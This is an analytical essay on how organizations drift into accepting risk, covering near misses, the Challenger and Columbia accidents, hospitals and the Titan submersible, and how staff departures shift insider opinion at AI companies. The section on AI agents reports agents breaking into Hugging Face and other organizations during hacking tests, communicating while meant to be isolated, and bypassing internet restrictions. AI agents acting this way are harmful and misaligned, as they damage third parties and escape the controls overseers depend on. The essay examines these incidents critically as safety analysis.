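People who accepted more risk after a near miss had not necessarily changed their estimate of the probability of failure. The engineer with the seven burns revised that probability in light of new evidence, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that such revisions did not account for their results. They suggest that people calculate a probability by following rules, while a feeling of danger comes from association, so one can fall without the other. In Weber and Hsee's formula, R, the perceived risk, would fall while the probability stayed the same.

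If NASA's staff reacted the same way, a survey asking them for the probability of an accident each year might have found no change, even as they became willing to launch in worse conditions. An observer would probably conclude that they had become more tolerant of risk. But people in these experiments were given failure data, so they could stick to a figure regardless of how they felt. Engineers who have to estimate the probability themselves may let their feelings influence the estimate.

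*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) offers another explanation, base-rate neglect, which is giving too little weight to how often something happens in general. An engineer may know that one joint in fifty fails, yet think mainly of the joint she inspected last week, which held. According to the theory behind Kirshner's four studies, people neglect base rates more when they think about a situation concretely, because they then give more weight to the details of the case at hand. If that is right, people who handle the hardware every day could be more prone to this mistake than people who see only the statistics. That last step is conjecture, since people who handle the hardware also know more about it.

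Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can lead people to underestimate a hazard. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both the professional risk experts and the members of the public they studied took fewer precautions against later flooding or hurricanes if they had experienced a near miss.

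### "We coped" or "we almost failed"

The same event can frighten one person and reassure another. The badly burned nozzle seal of 1985 alarmed Roger Boisjoly, but Lawrence Mulloy treated it as a special case.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, set out to explain when a near miss makes people complacent and when it makes them act. Their settings included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. They counted as near misses only good outcomes that depended on chance, not disasters averted by a heroic last-minute effort. The distinction matters because a crew that skilfully shuts down a failing reactor has shown that it can handle that failure, which a crew saved by a change in the wind has not.

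According to an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions. In an article for PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, Robin Dillon calls such events "resilient" near misses because people take them as a sign that the system is robust. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people notice how close the disaster came. One of her examples is a house that escapes a mudslide because trees happened to stand in the way. The owner could conclude that mudslides don't reach his house, or that the trees may not be enough next time.

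So a near miss doesn't always lead to complacency. Dillon also cites a hurricane study that found no "cry wolf" effect, the tendency to stop heeding warnings after a false alarm. The experiments mostly recorded what people chose in an invented situation soon after reading about it, so they can't show whether the effect of near misses lasts through years of work on a real hazard, where colleagues argue about the evidence and a mistake can kill someone.

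### What airlines learn from

Airlines record many incidents that end harmlessly, so their records offer a test outside the laboratory. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines an incident as any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", as quoted in Georgetown University's announcement of the research. This includes far more than the narrowest escapes.

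*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examines whether American commercial airlines learn from near misses as well as from accidents. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only if there were obvious signs of a major risk. Madsen worries that incidents which look benign "might be slipping through the cracks", though he also says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

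This fits the distinction between resilient and vulnerable near misses, but there are other explanations. A crash brings new rules and bad publicity, which could force an airline to change even if it had learned nothing itself. Airlines also can't investigate every minor incident equally, and it makes sense to start with those that look dangerous. Above all, the airline study is evidence only that airlines missed lessons from near misses, whereas the experiments found that people took more risk after them.

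An organization can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research that examined two decades of anomalies in NASA's unmanned missions and found that people reported fewer near misses when the safety climate was weak. So a drop in reports may mean that a project has become safer, or that people no longer think its problems are worth reporting.

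### Trimming a margin until something breaks

A team that survives a near miss may carry on as before, or it may conclude that it was being too careful and cut back on precautions. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger* that organizations repeatedly cut back in this way, which they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. With repeated success, they become more confident that they will succeed again and get used to conditions that once worried them. If a part has held ten times, it seems reasonable to make it lighter or inspect it less often. Each change lowers the odds of success a little, and the process continues until there is a serious failure.

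A good record can hide rising risk. Suppose a program starts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and after each success its managers save a little money in a way that raises the rate by a fifth.

| Flight | Chance that this flight fails | Chance that all earlier flights succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 86% |
| 25 | 7.9% | 67% |
| 30 | 19.8% | 36% |

Two thirds of such programs would reach their 25th flight with a perfect record, and their managers would be more confident than ever, although the danger had by then grown almost eightyfold.

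Starbuck and Milliken differ from Dillon and Tinsley in holding that success changes people's beliefs about the probability of future success, not only how safe they feel. Both explanations could apply to the shuttle program, where people had no agreed estimate of that probability.

But engineering also makes progress by trimming margins. Engineers often make the first version of a part stronger than it needs to be, because they don't yet know the loads it will bear. If they never removed the excess, many aircraft would be too heavy to be useful, and money spent on a needlessly thick beam couldn't be spent strengthening a weak one. Starbuck and Milliken's example is also a program that ended in disaster. Projects that cut their margins and stopped in time don't lead to public inquiries, so a theory built on disasters will make trimming look more dangerous than it is. And if trimming continues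 "until a serious failure occurs", a project that hasn't failed yet can't disprove the theory.

It should still be possible to tell before an accident whether a team is learning or drifting into accepting more risk. A team that is learning breaks some parts on the ground to find out where they fail, rather than inferring their strength from their survival so far. It also decides in advance what result would make it stop, and sometimes restores a safety margin. A team that raises its limit each time a result exceeds it is drifting.

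Engineers can also test their understanding by forecasting minor damage, because it is much more common than disaster. Suppose they predict that wear on a seal will stay below half a millimetre on 95% of flights. Over 20 flights, they should expect wear to exceed that limit about once. If the forecast is right, the chance of this happening four or more times is only 1.6%, so four would be good evidence that they don't understand the seal, even if every flight has landed safely. The test works only if the limit is low enough that wear could exceed it.

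By these standards, Thiokol's work on the O-rings in early 1984 looked partly like learning, because its engineers had predicted the worst burn a ring would suffer and tested in the laboratory whether a ring could survive it. But NASA kept flying the shuttle after the nozzle seal burned far more than predicted in 1985.

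## Has the same drift been found in other organizations?

After Challenger, NASA came to accept another danger and lost a second shuttle. Researchers have described similar drift in hospitals, on railways and on oil rigs. Most of them studied cases where something had already gone wrong, so their work makes it plausible that drift is common but can't be used to estimate how often it ends in disaster.

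### Foam on the space shuttle

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the front edge of a wing.

The shuttle's designers had not expected the tank to shed foam, but it may have done so on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). On about 10% of the flights with visible evidence, foam came off the bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. As they had with the O-rings, engineers concluded after the first incident that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. They then took later strikes as evidence that the design was behaving as predicted.

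The shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were fragile, and NASA had budgeted from the start for replacing them between flights. Foam damage therefore looked like another routine maintenance problem. NASA called such strikes "in-family", meaning that engineers had seen similar ones before. It based this view on experience, without a thorough hazard analysis.

In October 2002 a large piece of bipod foam hit and damaged part of a booster. NASA had treated earlier losses of bipod foam as in-flight anomalies, but it gave this one the lower status of an "action" item. Managers set the deadline for dealing with the problem to fall after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. Nobody tested what bipod foam would do to the front edge of a wing. During Columbia's flight, engineers raised concerns about the foam strike, but managers decided it was no threat. A few days after the accident,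 the program's manager, Ron Dittemore, still doubted that foam was the cause. "We were comfortable with it," Vaughan quotes him as saying.

Acceptance seems to have gone further with the foam than with the O-rings. Before Challenger, booster engineers had written a series of increasingly worried memos, but the board found no similar series about the foam. A survey of NASA's staff in 2002 might have found wide agreement that foam was a maintenance issue.

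Yet NASA did stop launching, sometimes for months, when it found wiring malfunctions and cracked parts in strut assemblies. Everyone could see how those faults might destroy a shuttle, but it was harder to see how a piece of light foam could. Several trouble-free flights also usually followed each foam incident.

Columbia is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems. The board's chapter comparing the accident with Challenger concludes that NASA had "normalized" both problems, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote that chapter herself. NASA's own documents record how it downgraded the foam problem, so the evidence for that doesn't depend on her interpretation. But a second accident in the same program can't show that other organizations behave the same way.

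### Shortcuts in hospitals

*The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) argues that many serious medical errors come from violations of recognized standards, and that even flagrant violations can persist for years. An article about Banja's work, *Banja: Shortcuts and normalization of deviance* (2010), gives an example from one study, in which about 17% of anaesthesiologists removed blood pressure or heart-monitoring cables before the patient woke up.

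Removing the cables early gets the operating room ready sooner for the next patient. But the 17% figure covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show that the shortcut had spread. The anaesthesiologists may also have known how dangerous the shortcut was and accepted the risk.

An interview study, *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, shows more clearly how someone's standards can change. A hospital employee recalled a clinician who, on arriving from elsewhere, found it odd how loosely the hospital handled requests for blood. After a while, he said, you just accept that this is how things work. Loose rules were not why he had joined, so selection doesn't explain his change of view. But this is a colleague's account of one man's experience.

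Larger studies often start with cases in which someone was harmed. ASHRM's *Normalization of Deviance in Healthcare* (2021), a tip sheet from an American society for health care risk managers, cites an analysis of 245 closed malpractice claims, which found violations of standards and a poor safety culture. Patients rarely sue when a shortcut does no harm, so researchers can't tell from such claims how often staff take the same shortcuts safely.

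A hospital also differs from a rocket program in that following a rule may hurt someone. A nurse who waits for someone to fix a broken barcode scanner may give a drug too late. If she skips the scan, she departs from procedure but may still think scanning is important and want the scanner fixed.

### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was the company's chief executive. Less than eight weeks later, long before the official inquiries had finished, *Lessons from the Titan submersible* (Bakhtiari, 2023) presented the accident as a lesson in the normalization of deviance.

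Some of the evidence in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) fits the same pattern of drift. The support ship had often lost contact with OceanGate's submersible, Titan, on dives to the Titanic wreck, and the company did not treat this as an emergency. OceanGate also had a rule that three significant safety problems, or "strikes", should cancel a dive. Investigators found no dive that the company had cancelled under this rule, and no evidence that staff recorded strikes consistently.

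Titan's hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for deep dives, and OceanGate relied on sensors to warn of damage. During the 2022 season the sensors picked up loud noises from the hull, and after a dive that July the strain readings shifted. The Coast Guard concluded that the data were enough to signal serious structural failure, but that OceanGate's people had not reviewed them, had misunderstood them or had wilfully ignored them. Only a misunderstanding would clearly mean that they had the evidence and still underestimated the danger. The NTSB (2025), the American transport safety agency, also found that the company's analysis of the data was flawed.

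The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that OceanGate did not know how long the hull would survive repeated dives to the Titanic. That made the company's record of successful dives even less reassuring than NASA's record of successful launches, because each dive may have weakened the hull and brought it closer to failure.

In other respects, OceanGate was very different from NASA. Many people who knew about the danger never came to accept it. In 2018, submersible experts drafted a letter warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. The following year an experienced operator heard cracking on a test dive and warned Rush that the hull might have a defect. The director of engineering refused to approve that hull for the Titanic. Inspectors then found a large crack in it, and the company fired him soon afterwards.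 It told customers that it had cancelled the 2019 expedition because of a problem with the support ship and did not mention the crack. (The hull that imploded was a replacement.)

Vaughan concluded that people at NASA made a mistake together while mostly following their rules. The Coast Guard, by contrast, describes intimidation and deliberate misrepresentation at OceanGate, where Rush overruled his staff. If Rush sincerely believed in Titan, motivated reasoning explains his belief at least as well as drift does. He advanced the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and by 2023 it was asking employees to go temporarily without pay. He was also aboard Titan when the hull failed, so he probably didn't expect it to fail on that dive, though he may have been willing to take a large risk.

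### What the wider research contains

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for research on high-risk industries. They kept 33 papers from 147 search results. Fourteen of these papers were about health care and nine were about energy and process industries, such as chemicals and oil. The rest covered settings such as railways, aviation and firefighting. The researchers excluded papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents.

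The collection contains little new evidence. Sedlar and colleagues count 21 papers that used secondary data and another seven based on case studies. They describe the research as mostly conceptual and scattered across industries, with no agreed theory. In their own model, production pressure and a lack of bad consequences lead people to get used to a risk and deviate further, and the cycle repeats. They warn that nobody has tested the model and that only one person coded the papers.

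The papers also use the term in different ways. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, engineers reinterpreted signals of danger while following official procedure. The ASHRM tip sheet quotes a definition, which it attributes to Vaughan, in which people are so used to deviations that "they far exceed their own rules for elementary safety". NASA's waivers would fit that definition poorly, because the rules allowed them.

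Sedlar and colleagues use "risk normalization" to mean growing used to danger. They say it makes people more tolerant of risk and worse at perceiving weaknesses in their systems. They found references to it in 16 of the 33 papers, but in only three of the 14 on health care. About half of the papers therefore don't discuss the process most relevant to insiders' optimism.

The more useful studies looked at ordinary work. Naweed and colleagues observed and interviewed Australian train drivers, and found that they had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains run faster. Some journeys took place entirely under caution signals, so a caution no longer gave drivers much information. Paletz and colleagues interviewed 28 people in aviation. Experienced pilots reported getting used to bad weather, and took more risks in it than less experienced ones. They may have become complacent, but they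 may also have become better at flying through storms, or pilots who disliked the risk may have gone into other work.

The best numerical evidence comes from NASA. Dillon, Rogers and two colleagues counted the anomalies that staff reported on shuttle missions before and after each accident. According to Sedlar and colleagues, staff reported far more anomalies on early missions than on missions shortly before the accidents. Dillon and her colleagues think staff had more likely stopped reporting familiar problems than solved them.

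### The trouble with starting from disasters

*Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a 2024 paper on health care, observes that investigators can nearly always find warning signs after a major accident. We need to know how often they would find similar signs in organizations that had no accident.

Suppose ten of 1,000 chemical plants have a disaster, and inquiries find that eight of the ten had long tolerated departures from their safety standards. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen.

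| | Plants that tolerated departures | Disasters among them | Other plants | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerating departures makes no difference | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Tolerating departures is dangerous | 400 | 8 (2%) | 600 | 2 (0.3%) |

A plant that tolerates departures is no more likely than any other to have a disaster in the first row, but six times as likely in the second. Someone who read only the ten inquiry reports could not tell which row applied. To find out, researchers would have to examine plants without disasters just as closely, ideally before anyone knew which plants would fail.

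Hindsight can also affect what counts as a departure. If Columbia's wing had survived, the "in-family" label, which NASA introduced after Challenger to direct attention to more serious problems, might have looked sensible. And some departures are improvements, because experienced workers sometimes know that a rule is out of date.

People now apply the term "normalization of deviance" so widely that it can hide the cause of a problem. A hospital can stop staff from skipping scans by repairing the scanner. A company like OceanGate needs someone who can overrule the chief executive. Stricter enforcement of the rules would have done little about the O-rings, because NASA had followed its own procedures in approving the flights. NASA needed people who would question the analysis behind the approvals.

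Organizations that resist drift are harder to study because there is no accident to investigate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programs, which gave engineers more independence from schedules and budgets. The comparison is valuable, but the board chose these programs for their good records, which can be partly luck. The passenger submersibles that operate in Hawaii and Guam are more similar to Titan. The Coast Guard certifies them, and their pilots need licences and medical examinations. Commercial submersibles had a strong safety record under such rules, though most face far less water pressure than Titan did near the Titanic.

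NASA's response to its faulty wiring may be the most informative example, because the agency stopped flying because of one danger but kept flying despite another. This suggests that drift depends partly on the hazard. People are more likely to accept a problem if it recurs often, does little damage and has no obvious way of causing a disaster.

### Trust in AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. He considers these models too unreliable for a designer to assume that an agent will follow instructions. But if a company removes a human check to save time and nothing goes wrong, it may be tempted to remove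 the next one.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay because it addressed his own worry about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until it caused serious, well-publicized economic harm.

Rehberger argues by analogy, and the events of 2026 offer a partial test of that analogy. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages. People had been relying on a barrier that did not work, as they had with NASA's backup O-ring.

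That alone does not show drift. To match the history of the O-rings, staff would need to have noticed smaller breaches before July and accepted them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports earlier breaches at another company. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, going back to April, and the company disclosed this at the end of July. If its staff had known in April and carried on testing, that would resemble NASA's behaviour. If they discovered the breaches only later, they had failed to detect a danger, which is a different problem. The dates of the breaches and the disclosure fit either case.

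Anthropic had also changed its safety policy in February, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually explicit production pressure. It differs somewhat from what Vaughan described, because Anthropic openly changed its rule, whereas NASA kept its rule and reinterpreted the evidence. The effect may still be similar, since continuing without adequate safeguards would have broken the old pledge but may comply with the new policy. However, if a company never expected to keep such a pledge, withdrawing it is more honest than leaving it in place.

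The companies' responses to the summer's incidents are the best evidence against drift. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks, although its policy no longer contained the old pledge. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and paused one kind of training for two weeks. In late August it restarted its largest planned training run. On 20 September an agent got round a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause, which covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives this account. (The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which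 agents had probed American government websites.)

The repeated incidents suggest that the first fixes were inadequate. But OpenAI's response grew stronger, whereas in 1985 NASA waived its own launch constraint for six flights in a row. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A company that had come to regard such behaviour as normal would probably have released the model.

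Still, even a drifting organization may stop for an obvious danger, as NASA did for its wiring, and after July nobody could mistake a break-in at another company for a minor anomaly. Willison worried about the time before such an event. Drift would be easier to see in how companies treat small violations that never make the news, such as an agent reading a file it has no permission to open. If a company logged every violation and its response, a reviewer could check whether the kinds of violation that led it to stop a test in January still did so in December.

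## What happens to insider opinion when worried people leave?

When worried people leave a company, its staff become more optimistic on average only if calm people leave at a lower rate. Several researchers have resigned from AI companies since 2024 with public warnings about safety. To know whether such departures have made the remaining staff more optimistic on average, we would also have to know how often their calmer colleagues leave.

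### A falling average

Suppose a reactor company has 100 staff. Twenty put the chance of a serious accident at 30%, thirty put it at 10%, and fifty put it at 1%, so the average is 9.5%. Each year 30% of the most worried group leave, compared with 10% of the middle group and 5% of the calmest, and the company hires nobody. After three years about 72 people remain, and their average estimate is

(6.9 × 30% + 21.9 × 10% + 42.9 × 1%) / 71.6 ≈ 6.5%

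The 28 who left averaged 17%. Everyone who ever worked there still averages 9.5%, so the whole fall of 3 points comes from exit.

More generally, the change in the average over one year is

−Cov(r, q) / (1 − q̄)

Here r is a person's risk estimate, q is that person's chance of leaving during the year, and q̄ is the average of q across the staff. The covariance, Cov(r, q), is positive if people with higher estimates are more likely to leave. In the first year of the example, 11.5% of the staff leave and the covariance is about 1.03 percentage points, so the average estimate falls by 1.03/0.885 ≈ 1.2 points. If turnover were the same in every group, however high, the covariance would be zero and the average estimate would stay at 9.5%.

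Hiring can offset the fall or deepen it. In every row of this table except the first, the company hires enough people each year to keep its staff at 100.

| Recruits | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Same mix of views as the original staff | 9.5% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| All put the risk at 1% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
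| Half put it at 30%, three in ten at 10%, two in ten at 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The average stays steady only if recruits are about twice as worried as the staff they join. If they have the same mix of views as the original staff, the average eventually settles at 4.4%, because worried recruits soon leave and calm ones accumulate. Fast growth weakens the effect. If the company doubled every year and its recruits had the original mix of views, the average would still be 8.7% after three years, since most of the staff would be new. At a fast-growing AI company, the views of recruits may therefore matter more than who leaves.

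### Exit, voice and loyalty

Losing a worried engineer may matter more than the change in average opinion suggests, because she might have been the one to object to a dangerous test. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice). The people who care most about quality would complain the loudest, but they are often also the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go.

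One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained the most switched to trucks, and the railway could manage without their fares because the state supported it. An engineer with offers from three other companies can likewise leave instead of complaining.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. A loyal engineer who dislikes a decision will spend longer trying to reverse it. Her objections carry more weight if her managers think she might eventually leave. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. If he is right, worried employees have some power while they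 stay, because they could still leave.

Hirschman also considered harms that people can't escape by leaving. An AI researcher, for example, can't escape a global catastrophe by resigning. If her objections do any good, she has a reason to stay, and the worse her company behaves, the stronger that reason may seem. Hirschman saw this as a trap, because people who believe they must stay to prevent something worse may never find the right moment to leave. He was thinking of American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War but kept their jobs.

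A 2024 report for the State Department drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote it, said many of those who shared concerns in private expected to lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.

Public objection has since become more common. The July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow AI development is voice in Hirschman's sense, because its signatories still worked at the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list posted by a user called akrolsmir, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief science officer signed. But 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some employees still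 saw a risk in speaking openly.

### Evaporative cooling

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) compares a group that loses its doubters to a cloud of trapped atoms. Physicists can cool such a cloud by letting the fastest atoms escape. Each one carries away more than its share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average, although none of them had to slow down. In the same way, a group can become more extreme after a scandal or a failed prediction because its most sceptical members leave.

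Psychologists had used cognitive dissonance to explain why some groups become more fervent after being proved wrong, arguing that each member believes more strongly to avoid admitting a mistake. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the doubters leave, which makes the group more fervent on average even if no remaining member has changed. He adds that those who stay then hear arguments from only one side and encourage each other, so their own views become more extreme too.

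Compromise alone would not be enough for that step, because if the 72 people left in the reactor company all moved towards one another, they would end up around 6.5%, which is already their average. Their average would fall only if the calmer members persuaded them more than the worried ones did, or if they stopped hearing about problems that their former colleagues used to raise. Yudkowsky also warns against expelling outliers, because someone else then becomes the oddest member. Once everyone at 30% had gone, the people at 10% would look like alarmists.

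His examples are weaker than his argument, because neither comes with measurements of what members believed before and after the departures. One is the philosopher Ayn Rand's following, which split after her affair with a follower came to light and reportedly became more fanatical. The other is a mailing list that moved left after insults drove out most of its libertarians.

Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. According to the book, most of the committed members kept their faith when nothing happened and tried harder to win converts. Yudkowsky notes that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to arrive,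 and suggests that this person may have been a moderating influence.

This account has held up badly. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that the group was recruiting well before the prophecy failed and fell apart soon afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The researchers also interfered. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and on the decisive night he mocked Martin's first explanation of the failure, went outside, and came back declaring that his doubts were gone. Her message that the group's goodness had saved the world came only after this.

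The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the study's flaws do less harm to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believes, and that Martin and her main followers became more committed to UFOs despite the failure. Other experiments, such as the one with the boring task, also support the idea of dissonance. But because the group dissolved, it can't be used as evidence of how remaining members become more fervent, whether through dissonance or through the loss of doubters.

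Other failed prophecies don't clearly support evaporative cooling either. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that lost members, conviction and enthusiasm after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen. If evaporative cooling had been the main process, those who stayed should have been more convinced on average. Kelly also argues that research on failed prophecies suffers from survivorship bias, because surviving groups are easier to find and study than vanished ones. Average conviction must rise if doubters leave and the remaining members' views don't change, but nobody has shown that this is common.

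### Why researchers left AI companies

OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 are the clearest case of many worried people leaving in a short time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune that August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 remained. If his estimate is right, nearly half the group left within months. Even if average opinion at OpenAI hardly changed, far fewer people there had the job of raising safety concerns.

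People who left OpenAI gave several reasons. Two key members of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, said the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the dangers, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, spoke to three people who left after the board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. In *Scoop*, he reports that they complained of broken promises and had lost faith in Altman and in the company's commitment to safety. A person can distrust a chief executive without thinking that AI is likely to kill everyone, so departures like these don't show how high the leavers' risk estimates were.

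Individual researchers have given equally mixed reasons for resigning:

| Who left | Stated reason | Mainly about catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Companies are unprepared for future AI, and one person at the top could make decisions for everyone | Partly |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", and a world in peril from bioterrorism and other dangers | Partly |
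| An OpenAI researcher, February 2026 | AI could manipulate its users in ways nobody yet understands | No |
| A Google DeepMind researcher | The company's deal with the Pentagon | No |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing to build self-improving superintelligence | Yes |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, by early October 2026 | Companies are careless and lack a strong safety culture | Mostly no |

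CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) discusses the OpenAI researcher who warned of manipulation alongside Sharma, who had led a research team on safeguards. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* likewise mentions the dispute over the Pentagon deal in a list of people who quit over "fears of AI doom". Assuming that everyone on such lists left because they saw a high probability of extinction would exaggerate how many departures were about catastrophe.

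Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, so he knew its safety work in detail. In his resignation essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he agreed with others who had left that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and said that fixing this would require a change of culture as well as new rules. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk. If Mowshowitz is right, Robinson's departure would barely change the staff's average estimate of extinction risk, but it removed someone with high standards for how a company should handle ordinary dangers.

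People can also leave involuntarily. In the same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to Mowshowitz. If worried employees are fired at a higher rate than others, dismissals shift the average opinion of those who remain in the same way resignations do, whatever the reasons for the firings.

Some of these people moved from one AI company to another. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI. Such moves can change the average risk estimate at each company without changing the industry's average. If an engineer who puts the risk at 10% leaves a company where the average is 5% for one where it is 15%, the average falls at both companies, even though nobody has changed their mind or left the industry.

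### Who speaks on the way out

Resignations that reach the news are an unrepresentative sample of all resignations. Suppose 100 people leave a company in a year, five of them because they fear a catastrophe. If four of those five publish a warning and only two of the other 95 say anything newsworthy, then two thirds of the public resignations are about catastrophe, compared with 5% of all departures. The public can also underestimate how many people left out of fear. If three of the four who would have spoken are afraid to, the public hears from only one of the five.

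Marcus's interviews with three former OpenAI employees suggest that few people who leave speak openly. Almost everything the three told him was off the record, and only Saunders agreed to be named, despite what Marcus calls economic and legal pressure.

Exit agreements were one source of such pressure. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it dropped the condition. That July, insiders complained that the company's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from raising such concerns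 and published a whistleblowing policy a few months later, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts.

Unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay for a set time, can keep worried people in a company while making them quieter. An agreement that puts earned shares at risk instead silences people after they leave. An engineer due to receive $500,000 of unvested shares over the next year has a reason both to put off resigning and to avoid being fired. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff can be dismissed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts, which may discourage them from reporting problems.

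Owning shares may also affect when employees resign. If many wait until after a public share sale, a burst of resignations may follow even if nobody has become more worried. Many employees who aren't worried might also leave, since they would have the money to do something else.

Public resignations are also weaker evidence of how dangerous the writer thought the technology was than they seem. Someone who has just given up a highly paid job has a decision to justify, and dissonance theory predicts that she may come to see the danger as greater than she did before she left. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". It is fair to question how well Coxon knew Anthropic, but his post refers to three years of work at both companies. A short stay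 would also suggest that he brought much of his worry with him.

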